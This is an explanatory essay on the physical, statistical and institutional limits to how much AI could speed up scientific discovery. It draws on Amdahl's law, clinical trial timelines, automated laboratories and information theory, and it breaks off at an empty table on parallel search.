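# Physical and informational limits on the speed of scientific discovery

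## What it means for discovery to have a speed limit

The speed of scientific discovery depends on more than how clever scientists are. Cells divide at their own rate, and a single measurement provides limited information. Computers use energy, telescopes cost money, and regulators want evidence before they approve a drug. These limits have always existed, but AI has made them matter more. If machines can do most of the reasoning in research cheaply, progress should speed up until something other than reasoning holds it back. People disagree about how soon that would happen. Some expect gains of well under twofold in fields that depend on building and testing things, while others expect a century of progress in medicine within ten years.

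### Research as a loop

Most research is a loop in which someone proposes an idea, tests it, analyses the result, checks that the result holds up, and builds the next idea on it. A chemist who wants a better catalyst picks a compound, makes it, measures how fast the reaction runs, works out what the result means, repeats the measurement in case the sample was contaminated, and then picks the next compound. In mathematics, the test is an attempted proof, and checking means reading it line by line or running it through a proof-checking program.

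AI would speed up some steps more than others. Proposing and analysing consist almost entirely of cognitive labour, meaning reasoning, coding, designing and analysing by people or machines. Testing usually means waiting for something physical to happen. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, lists the separation of current AI systems from experimental reality among their main limitations. Checking involves both cognitive labour and physical waiting, and it can fall behind even when the tests run fast. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) includes among its possible limits the rate at which human scientists can absorb and verify a large volume of findings.

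The share of time each step takes depends on the field. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper about using AI in computer systems research (which tries to make systems such as databases and networks run faster), reports a survey of 31 PhD students. They spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. The paper's method automates these two steps, which together take a little over 40% of the time. The remaining work includes formulating the problem and building the simulator for testing solutions. The sample is small, and a test in this field only requires running a program, so a biology laboratory would divide its time quite differently.

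### What to count

Anyone who claims that discovery has become ten times faster needs something to count.

Accepted results, such as published papers, proved theorems and approved drugs, are the easiest thing to count. But scientists published about 500 times as many papers a year in 2015 as in 1900, and it would be hard to argue that they were learning 500 times as much. Another option is to count only the better results. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) does this by looking for research that is both highly novel and highly impactful. This measure is more sensible but slower, because a paper's impact can take years to show.

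Information theory offers a unit that does not depend on anyone's opinion of a paper. A bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If a question has several possible answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

and an experiment's yield is the amount by which it lowers H. Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely compounds works. The uncertainty is 10 bits, and a test that rules out half of the compounds removes one of them. Bits are a good way to compare experiments on the same question. They are a poor way to compare questions. A drug with a 10% chance of working carries only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, less than the coin toss, although the answer might matter to millions of patients. Mathematics fits even worse: the axioms already settle whether a theorem is true, so for an ideal reasoner a proof removes no uncertainty at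 all.

A third candidate is improvement in some measured quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers can check the figure, and it tracks something that people want. But the rate still depends on the choice of scale. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, progress is steady when counted in doublings but accelerating when counted in transistors. Many fields, such as evolutionary biology, also have no such number.

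The difficulty of defining a unit of knowledge mostly goes away when the goal is fixed. If a vaccine used to take ten years to develop and now takes two, the acceleration factor (the old duration divided by the new one) is five.

### Latency and throughput

Even with a fixed goal, "faster" can mean lower latency, the time one experiment takes from start to result, or higher throughput, the number of results per unit of time. A hospital network that keeps 100 five-year trials running, with staggered starts, gets 20 results a year. Doubling the number of trials would raise throughput to 40 results a year, but each trial would still take five years.

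If trials are independent, such as tests of 100 unrelated drugs, what matters is throughput, the number of trials completed per year. But if the design of one five-year trial depends on the outcome of another, the two take ten years no matter how many hospitals take part. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another. A related idea is non-compressible time, the part of a project's duration that stays fixed however fast everything else becomes.

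### Kinds of limit

A hard limit is one set by a law of nature or a theorem, so no spending or skill can remove it. For example, no signal travels faster than light, and no method that uses only yes-or-no questions can guarantee finding one item among 1,024 in fewer than ten questions.

Most of what slows research down is easier to change than a physical or informational limit. Better instruments can remove engineering constraints, and more money can remove economic ones. Institutional constraints come from rules and habits, and can cause surprisingly long delays. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the genomics researcher Ran Blekhman lists legal agreements between universities and approvals for access to protected genomic data, which take many months, as well as visa delays and peer review, where revisions can take years. A legislature or a journal could in principle change any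 of these.

A limit on one experimental system is easy to mistake for a limit on discovery itself. If a cell line divides once a day, that rate is more or less a natural limit for that cell line, but no physical law prevents researchers from learning the same thing from a faster-growing cell or a simulation.

At any moment, one limit usually sets the pace of discovery, and relaxing any other changes little. This is the binding limit. A laboratory with a six-week queue for its only microscope gains almost nothing from a second data analyst. Buying another microscope shortens the queue until something else, perhaps the supply of samples, becomes the binding limit.

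The case of most interest here is heavy automation, in which machines are assumed to do nearly all the reasoning, coding and analysis in research, cheaply and in large numbers. Cognitive labour would then stop being the binding limit almost everywhere, and we can ask what would replace it.

### Amdahl's law

A short formula from computer engineering shows how the slow parts of a job limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against building machines from many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in real programs did housekeeping on data, and this work seemed to run only in sequence. He thought special hardware might halve this work but was unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that the whole program could run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors did the rest.

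The paper contained no equations, and the formula that now bears Amdahl's name came later. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. Let p be the share of that time which someone finds a way to accelerate, and s the factor by which it accelerates. The accelerated part now takes p/s, and the remainder still takes 1 − p, so

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of a project becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of its original time, a speedup of about 4.8. Even if infinitely fast machines cut the 0.008 to zero, the 0.2 would remain, so the speedup can never exceed 5.

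| Share of the work accelerated (p) | Speedup if that share runs 10 times faster | Speedup if it runs 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Duraisamy (2025) applies the formula to whole fields in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address about 90% of what holds back pure mathematics and perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, where companies must build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. Those shares would limit the speedup to 10 times in mathematics and 1.4 times in aviation. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, the two automated stages make up 41.6% of systems researchers' work, which would limit the speedup to 1.7 times.

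Once the machines are fast, p matters far more than s. In the 80% row, raising s from 100 to a million adds only 4% to the overall speedup, while raising p from 80% to 90% doubles the ceiling. So a disagreement about how much AI can accelerate a field is mostly a disagreement about how much of the work AI does not speed up, and people have misjudged that share before. In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could write a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel computer than on a single processor. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (Denning, 1988) pointed out that choosing 200 amounted to assuming that at least half a percent of any practical program is sequential.

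By 1988, a group at Sandia National Laboratories had achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 with three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share of the programs was 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) explains that the formula assumes a problem of fixed size, but people who get a bigger computer normally run a bigger problem. If the serial part takes a share s′ of the running time on N processors and the parallel part takes p′, a single processor would need s′ + Np′ times as long to do the same work, so the speedup keeps growing with N.

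In research, taking on more questions is the equivalent of taking on a bigger problem in computing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models people working with AI agents, applies Amdahl's ceiling to a single task, where the serial share is the novel part that needs human judgement. It also follows Gustafson in showing that agents can get through more routine problems in the same time. More agents can therefore increase throughput even when they can't reduce latency any further. For example, a thousand AI-run laboratories might study a thousand diseases at once without curing any one of them sooner.

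Amdahl's law has other weaknesses as a model of science. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted chip design, gives an example in which generation takes 20% of the time, and making it 20 times faster speeds up the whole workflow by a factor of only 1.235. The paper adds that real workflows are not serial, and that the accelerated share changes once AI also helps with specification, debugging and verification. The part that isn't accelerated can shrink too. Suppose the slow 20% in the earlier example consists of ten rounds of experiments, and better reasoning makes five rounds enough. The total time falls to 0.1 + 0.008 of the original, and the speedup rises from 4.8 to 9.3, although no experiment runs any faster. Economists would ask to what extent thinking and testing are complements, inputs that are of little use without each other. Amdahl's law can't be used to determine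 this, because it treats the unaccelerated part as fixed.

### Amodei's essay and its forecast

Much of the present debate goes back to a 2024 essay by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who used to work in biology and neuroscience. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrows a question from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and more pilots do not help if it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes to ask in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much does being smarter help with a given task, and over what period? The essay's answer is a list of five factors that limit intelligence or complement it:

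- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware run at a fixed speed, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
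- Constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws, including the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

Physical laws set hard limits on the speed of discovery, and chaos comes close to doing so. Amodei expects many of the other limits to weaken over time, as intelligence makes it possible to work around them. For example, a new method might let researchers learn in a dish what used to require live animals.

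The forecast for biology rests on this picture. Amodei predicts that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and argues that more talent could multiply the rate of such discoveries by ten or more. The same few people often make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to put it to use. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

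The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because the neglected clue is obvious only in hindsight. In the 1980s it was one of thousands of curiosities, and finding out which ones mattered might have taken a great many experiments. The argument from independence is stronger, and it explains why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average rate is at least as high in the first case. Experiments take time and need a certain number of repetitions, and this latency delays the first results however many projects run in parallel.

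Amodei has since repeated the forecast in plainer terms. In September he again gave a range of five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". That timing fits the essay's more aggressive timeline, which pointed to 2031 to 2036, but the claim is stronger. In the essay, Amodei thought reductions of 95% or more in cancer were possible, expected some rare malignancies to persist, and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. In August, according to Constantin's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*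 (2026), he had said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they have not delivered.

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year cures impossible. Other medical experts objected that the necessary trials take too long, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Amodei had tried to answer that objection in the essay, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. He pointed to the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which worked very well and won approval in nine months. But researchers testing a vaccine in a pandemic can count infections within weeks, while those testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait for untreated people to fall ill. A stronger effect reduces the number of patients needed more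 readily than it shortens that wait.

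## How long experiments take

Under heavy automation, the thinking between experiments would take almost no time, so a project could move only as fast as its experiments. An experiment can be slow because the process under study is slow, or because researchers are waiting for a sample to arrive or a form to be signed. A project plan may not distinguish these two kinds of delay, but AI and money affect them very differently.

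### Waits inside the experiment

A population of dividing cells doubles at regular intervals. If T is the time between divisions, growing from N₀ cells to N takes

t = T × log₂(N / N₀)

Many human cell lines divide about once a day, so growing one edited cell into a million takes 20 doublings, or about 20 days. The bacterium E. coli can divide every 20 minutes and would reach a million cells in under seven hours. Starting with a thousand human cells would halve the time, but not if all the cells must descend from one edited cell.

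Experiments on animals take longer. A tumour in a mouse takes weeks to grow large enough for researchers to tell whether a drug shrinks it. Breeding a mouse colony to the right genotype takes many months, as Blekhman points out, and some disease models produce their first useful results only after the animals have aged. A mouse lives two or three years, so testing whether a drug extends its life takes about that long.

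In studies of patients, the outcome being measured often determines the minimum duration. Researchers cannot observe five-year survival after two years, and this is about as close to a hard limit as experimental time gets. They can shorten the study only by choosing an outcome that can be measured sooner.

Chemical reactions are easier to speed up. As a rough rule, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature, so a 50 °C rise would make it about 32 times faster if the heat did not destroy the product. Some large speedups come from changing the process in this way. One automated platform reportedly cut sintering (heating a powder until it fuses into a solid) from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes.

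Large instruments take years to build. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008, even though the main tunnel already existed. Engineers had to design a magnet, test prototypes, manufacture more than a thousand magnets, install them and cool them down, roughly in that order. No law of nature requires this to take 14 years, and more factories could have made the magnets sooner, but it is hard to imagine any budget reducing the total to one year.

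### Waits around the experiment

Laboratory experiments often involve only short waits. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* puts biology's intrinsic timescales at hours to days. Projects take years partly because of what happens between experiments.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues at the Medical University of Vienna collected figures for some of these delays in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper in each round. A protein-engineering project that used an automated laboratory took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. If they are right, the speed of cell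 growth and protein folding did not account for more than nine-tenths of the six months.

The San Francisco startup Capable says it can go from an AI-designed drug molecule to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman notes that the company did this by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. This removes delays from queuing, ethics review and shipping, but a 24-hour experiment can only detect effects that appear within a day.

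### Adding up the fixed part

Hebenstreit and colleagues also tried to estimate how much faster a whole biomedical project could go. They divided research into nine tasks and counted only one, carrying out the experiments, as physical. They extracted 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 times or much higher, above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for cognitive ones. The researchers considered a speedup of 2 times realistic for current AI on both kinds of task. For advanced future systems, they assumed 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones.

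Their formula is Amdahl's law written in months:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

A three-year project might, for example, consist of 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of waiting on biological processes. The cognitive work and the other 9 months of laboratory work can be shortened, each by a separate factor.

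| Scenario | Cognitive work (months) | Compressible lab work (months) | Fixed biology (months) | Total (months) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 | 1 |
| Current AI (2x for both) | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Future AI (100x and 25x) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Infinitely fast AI and robots | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The fixed part's share of the project grows from 8% to 83% in the third scenario. Making the rest infinitely fast would save only another 18 days.

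The result depends heavily on the 3 fixed months, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. If the fixed time were 9 months, which is plausible for a study of ageing mice, the ceiling would fall from 12 times to 4. The factor of 100 is also generous, because it rests on single tasks, while a whole project includes work that nobody has timed. In one of those tasks, software wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, whereas human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours.

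The team asked eight biomedical researchers about its assumptions. Each had led or coordinated a project that was published in a prominent journal. Their projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the example project. They spent about 20 of those months running experiments and 14 getting the paper published.

Seven of the eight respondents thought a 25-fold speedup of their experiments was too optimistic. They were just as sceptical of a 100-fold speedup for some of the thinking. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought it was too high, as did seven of eight for generating hypotheses. They found such speedups more believable for paperwork, with four of seven accepting the figure for ethics approval and four of eight for writing the manuscript.

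The eight respondents also disagreed about how much biological and physical time limits would slow them down. Three called the limits crucial, one major, two moderate, one minor and one insignificant. One said that taking blood from 200 people "simply takes a definite time". Eight people are too few to settle the question, and they had seen the published speedups before giving their opinions, but the spread makes sense if the fixed share varies a lot between projects. Another respondent had spent 12 months of experiments optimising the wrong thing, and better judgement might have saved that year without making any experiment faster.

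### What automated laboratories speed up

In an automated or "self-driving" laboratory, robots run the experiments and software usually chooses the next ones. *Infrastructure First* (2026) cites a system that makes up to 6,048 thin films a day, while a chemist working by hand rarely runs more than ten organic reactions. At that rate, the system finishes a film every 14 seconds on average, though each film may take longer to make.

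A mobile robot chemist that Burger and colleagues described in 2020 ran 688 experiments in 8 days. By hand, each would have taken about half a day, or 344 days in all, so the robot was 43 times as fast overall. It handled 16 samples at once, which accounts for a factor of 16, and the remaining factor of 2.7 is roughly what one would expect from running through nights and weekends. The robot finished a batch every four and a half hours on average, so an individual experiment was probably not much faster than a chemist's.

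This matters for the Vienna example because many of the physical speedups in its review are gains in throughput. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that robots are faster mainly because they process samples in parallel and run continuously. But their formula divides the duration of laboratory work by 25, which makes sense only if the experiments can run in parallel. If each experiment instead depends on the previous one, only the factor of 2.7 applies. The 9 compressible months then become 3.3, the project takes 6.6 months, and the speedup is 5.5 rather than 10.

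A recent collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested many mixtures in few rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how an AI model designed mixtures for making protein without living cells, and robots tested them. In six months they tried 29,527 different mixtures, about 160 a day. The best one cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% from the previous record, although staff had also improved the DNA template and the cell extract during the project.

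All this took only six rounds of design and testing. A mixture normally incubates for 20 hours, so six rounds require at least five days of incubation, less than 3% of the six months. The robots also had to handle 480 plates, and staff had to replace reagents that clogged the process and buy new ones that the model's designs required. Biology did not limit the number of rounds, and a laboratory that ran smaller batches and kept everything in stock could have completed many more.

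*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an experiment's time went to an AI agent and the robot arm it controlled, and how much to waiting. The agent saved the programs it wrote so that it could reuse them. On four repeated tasks, such as pouring and heating, the time that the agent and arm needed fell by 22 to 59% between the first and last runs. At least 84% of each saving came from less reasoning and programming. The instructions set the waits for heating and stirring, so those did not get shorter. The longest task, preparing a conductive gel, took 3 hours 39 minutes, of which 2 hours 1 minute was waiting, mostly for the gel to set in the heat. With an infinitely fast agent and arm, it would still have taken 2 hours 11 minutes, a speedup of 1.7 times. The team ran each condition only once, so the percentages are rough.

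Software can also save time by choosing experiments well. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the reported gains and found a median acceleration factor of 6. This factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs divided by the number the software needs. The most common reference method is choosing experiments at random, which few chemists do.

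Running fewer experiments can take longer if they have to run one after another. Suppose random choice needs 60 experiments, and software that learns from each result before choosing the next experiment needs 10. If each experiment takes 20 hours and all 60 fit on one plate, random choice finishes in 20 hours. The software uses less material but takes 200 hours. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) sensibly recommends that anyone who reports throughput also state the batch duration, the number of parallel devices and the cost of failed attempts.

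### A drug from target to approval

Medicine has the longest experiments of any large field, and unusually good records of how long they take. In the table, the durations for discovery and preclinical testing are older averages from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. The other durations cover 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The last column is a judgement about what takes most of the time.

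| Stage | Years | What fills the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: from a target in the body to a candidate drug | 4.5 | Cognitive labour and bench work |
| Preclinical testing | 1 | Biology: dosing animals and watching for harm |
| Phase I: safety in small groups | 2.3 | Recruitment and biology, with rising doses given in turn |
| Phase II: first evidence that the drug works | 3.6 | Recruitment, follow-up and preparing the next trial |
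| Phase III: large comparison trials | 3.3 | Recruitment and follow-up |
| Regulatory stage | 1.3 | Procedure |

These stages add up to 16 years. AI has the most room to save time in the first stage. One company reported reaching a preclinical candidate for pulmonary fibrosis in 18 months rather than the usual five or six years. That would cut about four years from the total without shortening the trials.

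Clinical trials have not become shorter. Clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), which used data from the research company IQVIA. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025. Most of the time between trials goes to analysing results, raising money and planning the next trial.

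The median clinical trial took more than 16 months to enrol its patients in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026). If each of three trials in a row took 16 months to fill, enrolment would account for 48 of the 126 months between phase I and approval. The regulatory stage takes another 16, which leaves 62 months for treating the last patients, following them up, analysing the data and preparing the next trial. This split is crude, because phase I trials usually fill faster than large ones. But it suggests that if faster administration cut enrolment and the regulatory stage to a tenth of their length, the 126 months would shrink to about 68, a speedup of 1.8.

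AI can already help match patients to clinical trials. TrialGPT 2.0, the system in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), takes about 22 seconds on average to suggest suitable trials for a patient. The patient still has to agree, pass the medical checks and live near enough to take part. Software also can't increase the number of people who have a disease. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, found that drugs for rare diseases took 1.5 years longer than comparable drugs, even though their trials are smaller.

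The same researchers studied 405 drugs that reached the American market between 2010 and 2020. The median time from the first human study to approval was 8.3 years, but a few drugs took far less. Elexacaftor, a component of a cystic fibrosis treatment, took 1,043 days. It was the manufacturer's fourth approved product for the disease, and the earlier ones had each taken more than 2,000 days. The biological minimum for some drugs is therefore under three years, although it could be much longer for a drug meant to prevent dementia.

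During the pandemic, regulators used emergency rules to review some COVID-19 treatments in as little as 15 days, according to *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19*. Clinical study still took up to 909 days, and was a long part of the total time for many products, because governments could not speed up the illness or the search for patients by decree.

### Surrogate endpoints

Trials can finish sooner if they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or blood pressure, which changes earlier than the outcome it stands in for, such as how long patients live. The FDA, the American drug regulator, can grant "accelerated approval" based on a surrogate and require further trials afterwards. Brown and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval spent 3 years less in clinical development, after adjusting for other factors. The true time saved could be smaller, because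 the drugs that qualify may have been more promising from the start.

Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, received accelerated approval after 984 days because it shrank many patients' tumours. Full approval followed 16 months later. The accelerated approval gave patients earlier access to the drug, which may have mattered a great deal to them, but it didn't let researchers find out any sooner how much longer the drug keeps people alive.

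A surrogate can also be badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on placebo.

Before relying on a surrogate, researchers need more than a correlation with the outcome. They need evidence from earlier trials that when a treatment improves the surrogate, it also improves the outcome by a predictable amount. Those trials have to last long enough to measure the outcome itself. A blood test for ageing might one day let researchers evaluate a drug in a year, but somebody would first have to follow treated people long enough to show that the test is reliable. A surrogate therefore saves much more time for the tenth drug of a kind than for the first,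 and it may not predict the outcome for a drug that works in a new way.

### Simulation instead of experiment

A good simulation would avoid the wait entirely. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left simulations out, so their ceiling of 12 times applies to research as people do it now.

Engineers trust simulations of bridges because they know the equations and have checked the results against many real bridges. Nobody has such equations for a whole cell, so researchers have to fit a model to measurements of how cells respond to disturbances, such as switching off a gene. Collecting those measurements means running the slow experiments first. Before trusting the model, researchers also have to check that it predicts experiments they did not use to build it, of the kind it is supposed to replace. Accurate predictions for familiar drugs are weak evidence that the model will work for a drug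 with an unfamiliar mechanism.

Models can be useful long before they replace a trial. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using them to reject drugs that are likely to fail. The IQVIA Institute reports higher success rates for AI-driven programmes, which is early evidence that this works. If one in five drugs passed trials instead of one in ten, companies would run half as many trials per approved drug. Each trial would still take as long as before, so success rates and development times can rise together.

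When drugs are filtered out, nobody learns what would have happened to them. A reader of Blekhman's essay proposed checking the filter cheaply by testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones and comparing how often each group succeeds.

### Running rival branches at once

When experiments are cheap, a researcher who needs one result to choose the next experiment may be able to run every version of the next experiment without waiting. *Between Spark and Silicon* describes a mild form of this in chip design, where engineers check one part while they generate another, which shortens the project but leaves the total work the same. Drug companies also do this when they start phase II trials before phase I has ended.

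The number of experiments needed to test every combination at once grows quickly with the number of settings. If a process has five settings with ten possible values each, a researcher who optimises one setting at a time needs 50 experiments in five rounds. Testing every combination takes 100,000 experiments in a single round, and a facility that could start 6,048 a day would need 17 days to start them all. If a round takes 20 hours, optimising one setting at a time is faster, because five rounds finish in just over four days. If a round takes three months, testing everything at once is faster, taking about three and a half months instead of 15. Testing everything may also find a better combination, because the best value of one setting can depend on the others.

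Branching saves time only when the next experiment needs information from the previous one. When it needs a physical product of that experiment, such as an aged mouse or a tumour that has had time to grow, starting more branches does not save time.

Researchers have to repeat the most promising tests from a large parallel search, which adds at least one round to the project. If 5% of useless combinations appear to work by chance, 100,000 tests could produce 5,000 false successes. In medicine, a shortage of patients limits parallel testing. If ten companies each test a drug for the same rare disease at the same time, they must recruit from the same small group of people, so each trial takes longer to fill.

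## How much a single experiment can reveal

If each round of experiments takes the same time, a project that needs a thousand rounds can finish years after one that needs ten. The number of rounds a project needs depends on how much each result reveals. Better reasoning can increase that amount, but information theory, statistics and quantum mechanics limit how far.

### Information gain

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley used information theory to compare experiments for people whose purpose is, in the words of *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, "simply to gain knowledge". Lindley's measure, the expected information gain, is the average amount by which an experiment lowers the uncertainty H:

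I = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the result)

As *Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows, this equals the mutual information between answer and result, a quantity that stays the same if the two swap places. So it is also true that

I = H(result) − average H(result, given the answer)

The last term cannot be negative, so an experiment can never reveal more than the uncertainty in its own result. A result with k possible values has at most log₂ k bits of uncertainty, reaching that maximum when all k values are equally likely. A yes-or-no test therefore yields at most 1 bit, and a reading on a scale with 1,000 distinguishable values yields at most about 10 bits.

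Most experiments yield much less information than the maximum. If exactly one of 1,024 compounds works, testing a mixture of half of them yields one bit, but testing a single compound yields only about 0.011 bits, because the result will almost certainly be no. Errors also reduce the yield. If the test on the mixture is wrong 10% of the time, it yields only 0.53 bits, and finding the compound takes roughly twice as many tests.

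An experiment with k possible outcomes can't reveal more than log₂ k bits, but engineers can often increase k. A DNA sequencer reads billions of letters in one run, each worth up to 2 bits. Most of those bits are irrelevant to any particular question, though. If a doctor only wants to know whether a patient carries a certain mutation, the run can't provide more than 1 useful bit.

Ginebra (2007) points out in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that statisticians do not fully agree on what counts as a valid measure of information. Lindley's measure depends on the starting probabilities, so two scientists with different opinions can expect to learn different amounts from the same experiment, though the ceiling applies to both.

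### Why precision is expensive

Many experiments estimate a number, such as the mass of a particle or the share of patients who relapse. If single measurements scatter with a standard deviation σ, the average of n independent measurements has an error of about σ/√n. Making the estimate ten times more precise therefore takes a hundred times as many measurements.

Averaging might seem a crude way to use data, and a brilliant statistician might hope to do better. The Cramér–Rao bound limits that hope. It applies to unbiased estimators, which are methods of turning data into an estimate that give the right answer on average. With n independent observations, every such method has

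standard error ≥ 1 / √(nF)

F, the Fisher information in one observation, measures how strongly the probabilities of the possible results change when the unknown number changes. For an event that happens with probability p, F = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so the standard error of an unbiased estimate from n observations is at least √(p(1 − p)/n). The observed share of patients who have the event has exactly this standard error, so no AI, however capable, can get a more precise unbiased estimate from the same observations.

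A biased estimator can have a smaller error than an unbiased one. If earlier trials found rates close to 5%, pulling a new estimate towards 5% will usually improve it. The improvement comes from the earlier trials, though, so the estimate may get worse if their patients were different from those in the new trial.

### The size of a clinical trial

Suppose 5% of patients on the usual treatment have a heart attack within a year, and researchers want to test whether a new drug lowers this to 4%. The usual approximation for the number of people they need in each arm of the trial is

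n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the drug does nothing, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the effect at 80% if it is real. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.04, the formula gives about 6,700 people per arm.

In a trial of that size, there would be about 335 heart attacks in one arm and 268 in the other, a difference of 67. Chance typically moves the difference by about 24 in either direction. With a tenth as many patients, the expected difference would be about 7 and the typical chance variation about 8, so no analysis could reliably distinguish the effect from chance.

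| Event rates compared | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% and 4.5% | 28,400 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 |
| 20% and 16% (patients at higher risk) | 1,400 |
| 5% and 1% (a much better drug) | 280 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of participants a trial needs, because the difference is squared in the formula. The last two rows show where intelligence could help most. An AI that predicts who is likely to have a heart attack would let researchers recruit patients at higher risk and detect the same proportional benefit with a fifth as many people. An AI that designs a much better drug would shrink the trial further, as Amodei argues.

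Prior knowledge and better measurement can also reduce the number of people a trial needs. If researchers knew that the rate on the usual treatment was exactly 5%, they could give everyone the new drug and would need about 3,500 people instead of 13,500. In practice they rarely know this, because patients and medical care change. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, researchers can measure everyone at the start as well as at the end. If the two readings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the number of patients required.

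Thousands of patients can take the drug at the same time, so none of this directly determines how long a trial takes. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) makes the same point about noisy calculations, where the statistical part of the error falls as 1/√N, with N the total number of measurements, even if they run in parallel. If enough patients exist, more money can make a trial more precise without making it longer. Problems in which one result determines the next test are harder to speed up.

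### Rounds against parallel tests

Imagine a chemist looking for the lowest concentration at which a compound works, among a million concentrations in increasing order. Testing the middle one shows which half contains the threshold, so 20 rounds of one test each are enough. With k tests per round, the chemist can space them evenly and divide the range into k + 1 parts. The results show which part contains the threshold, and the next round divides that part again. For N candidates this takes about

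rounds = log N / log(k + 1)

*On Parallel Searching* (Snir, 1985) gives this method for computers searching a sorted list and shows that no other method needs fewer rounds in the worst case.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
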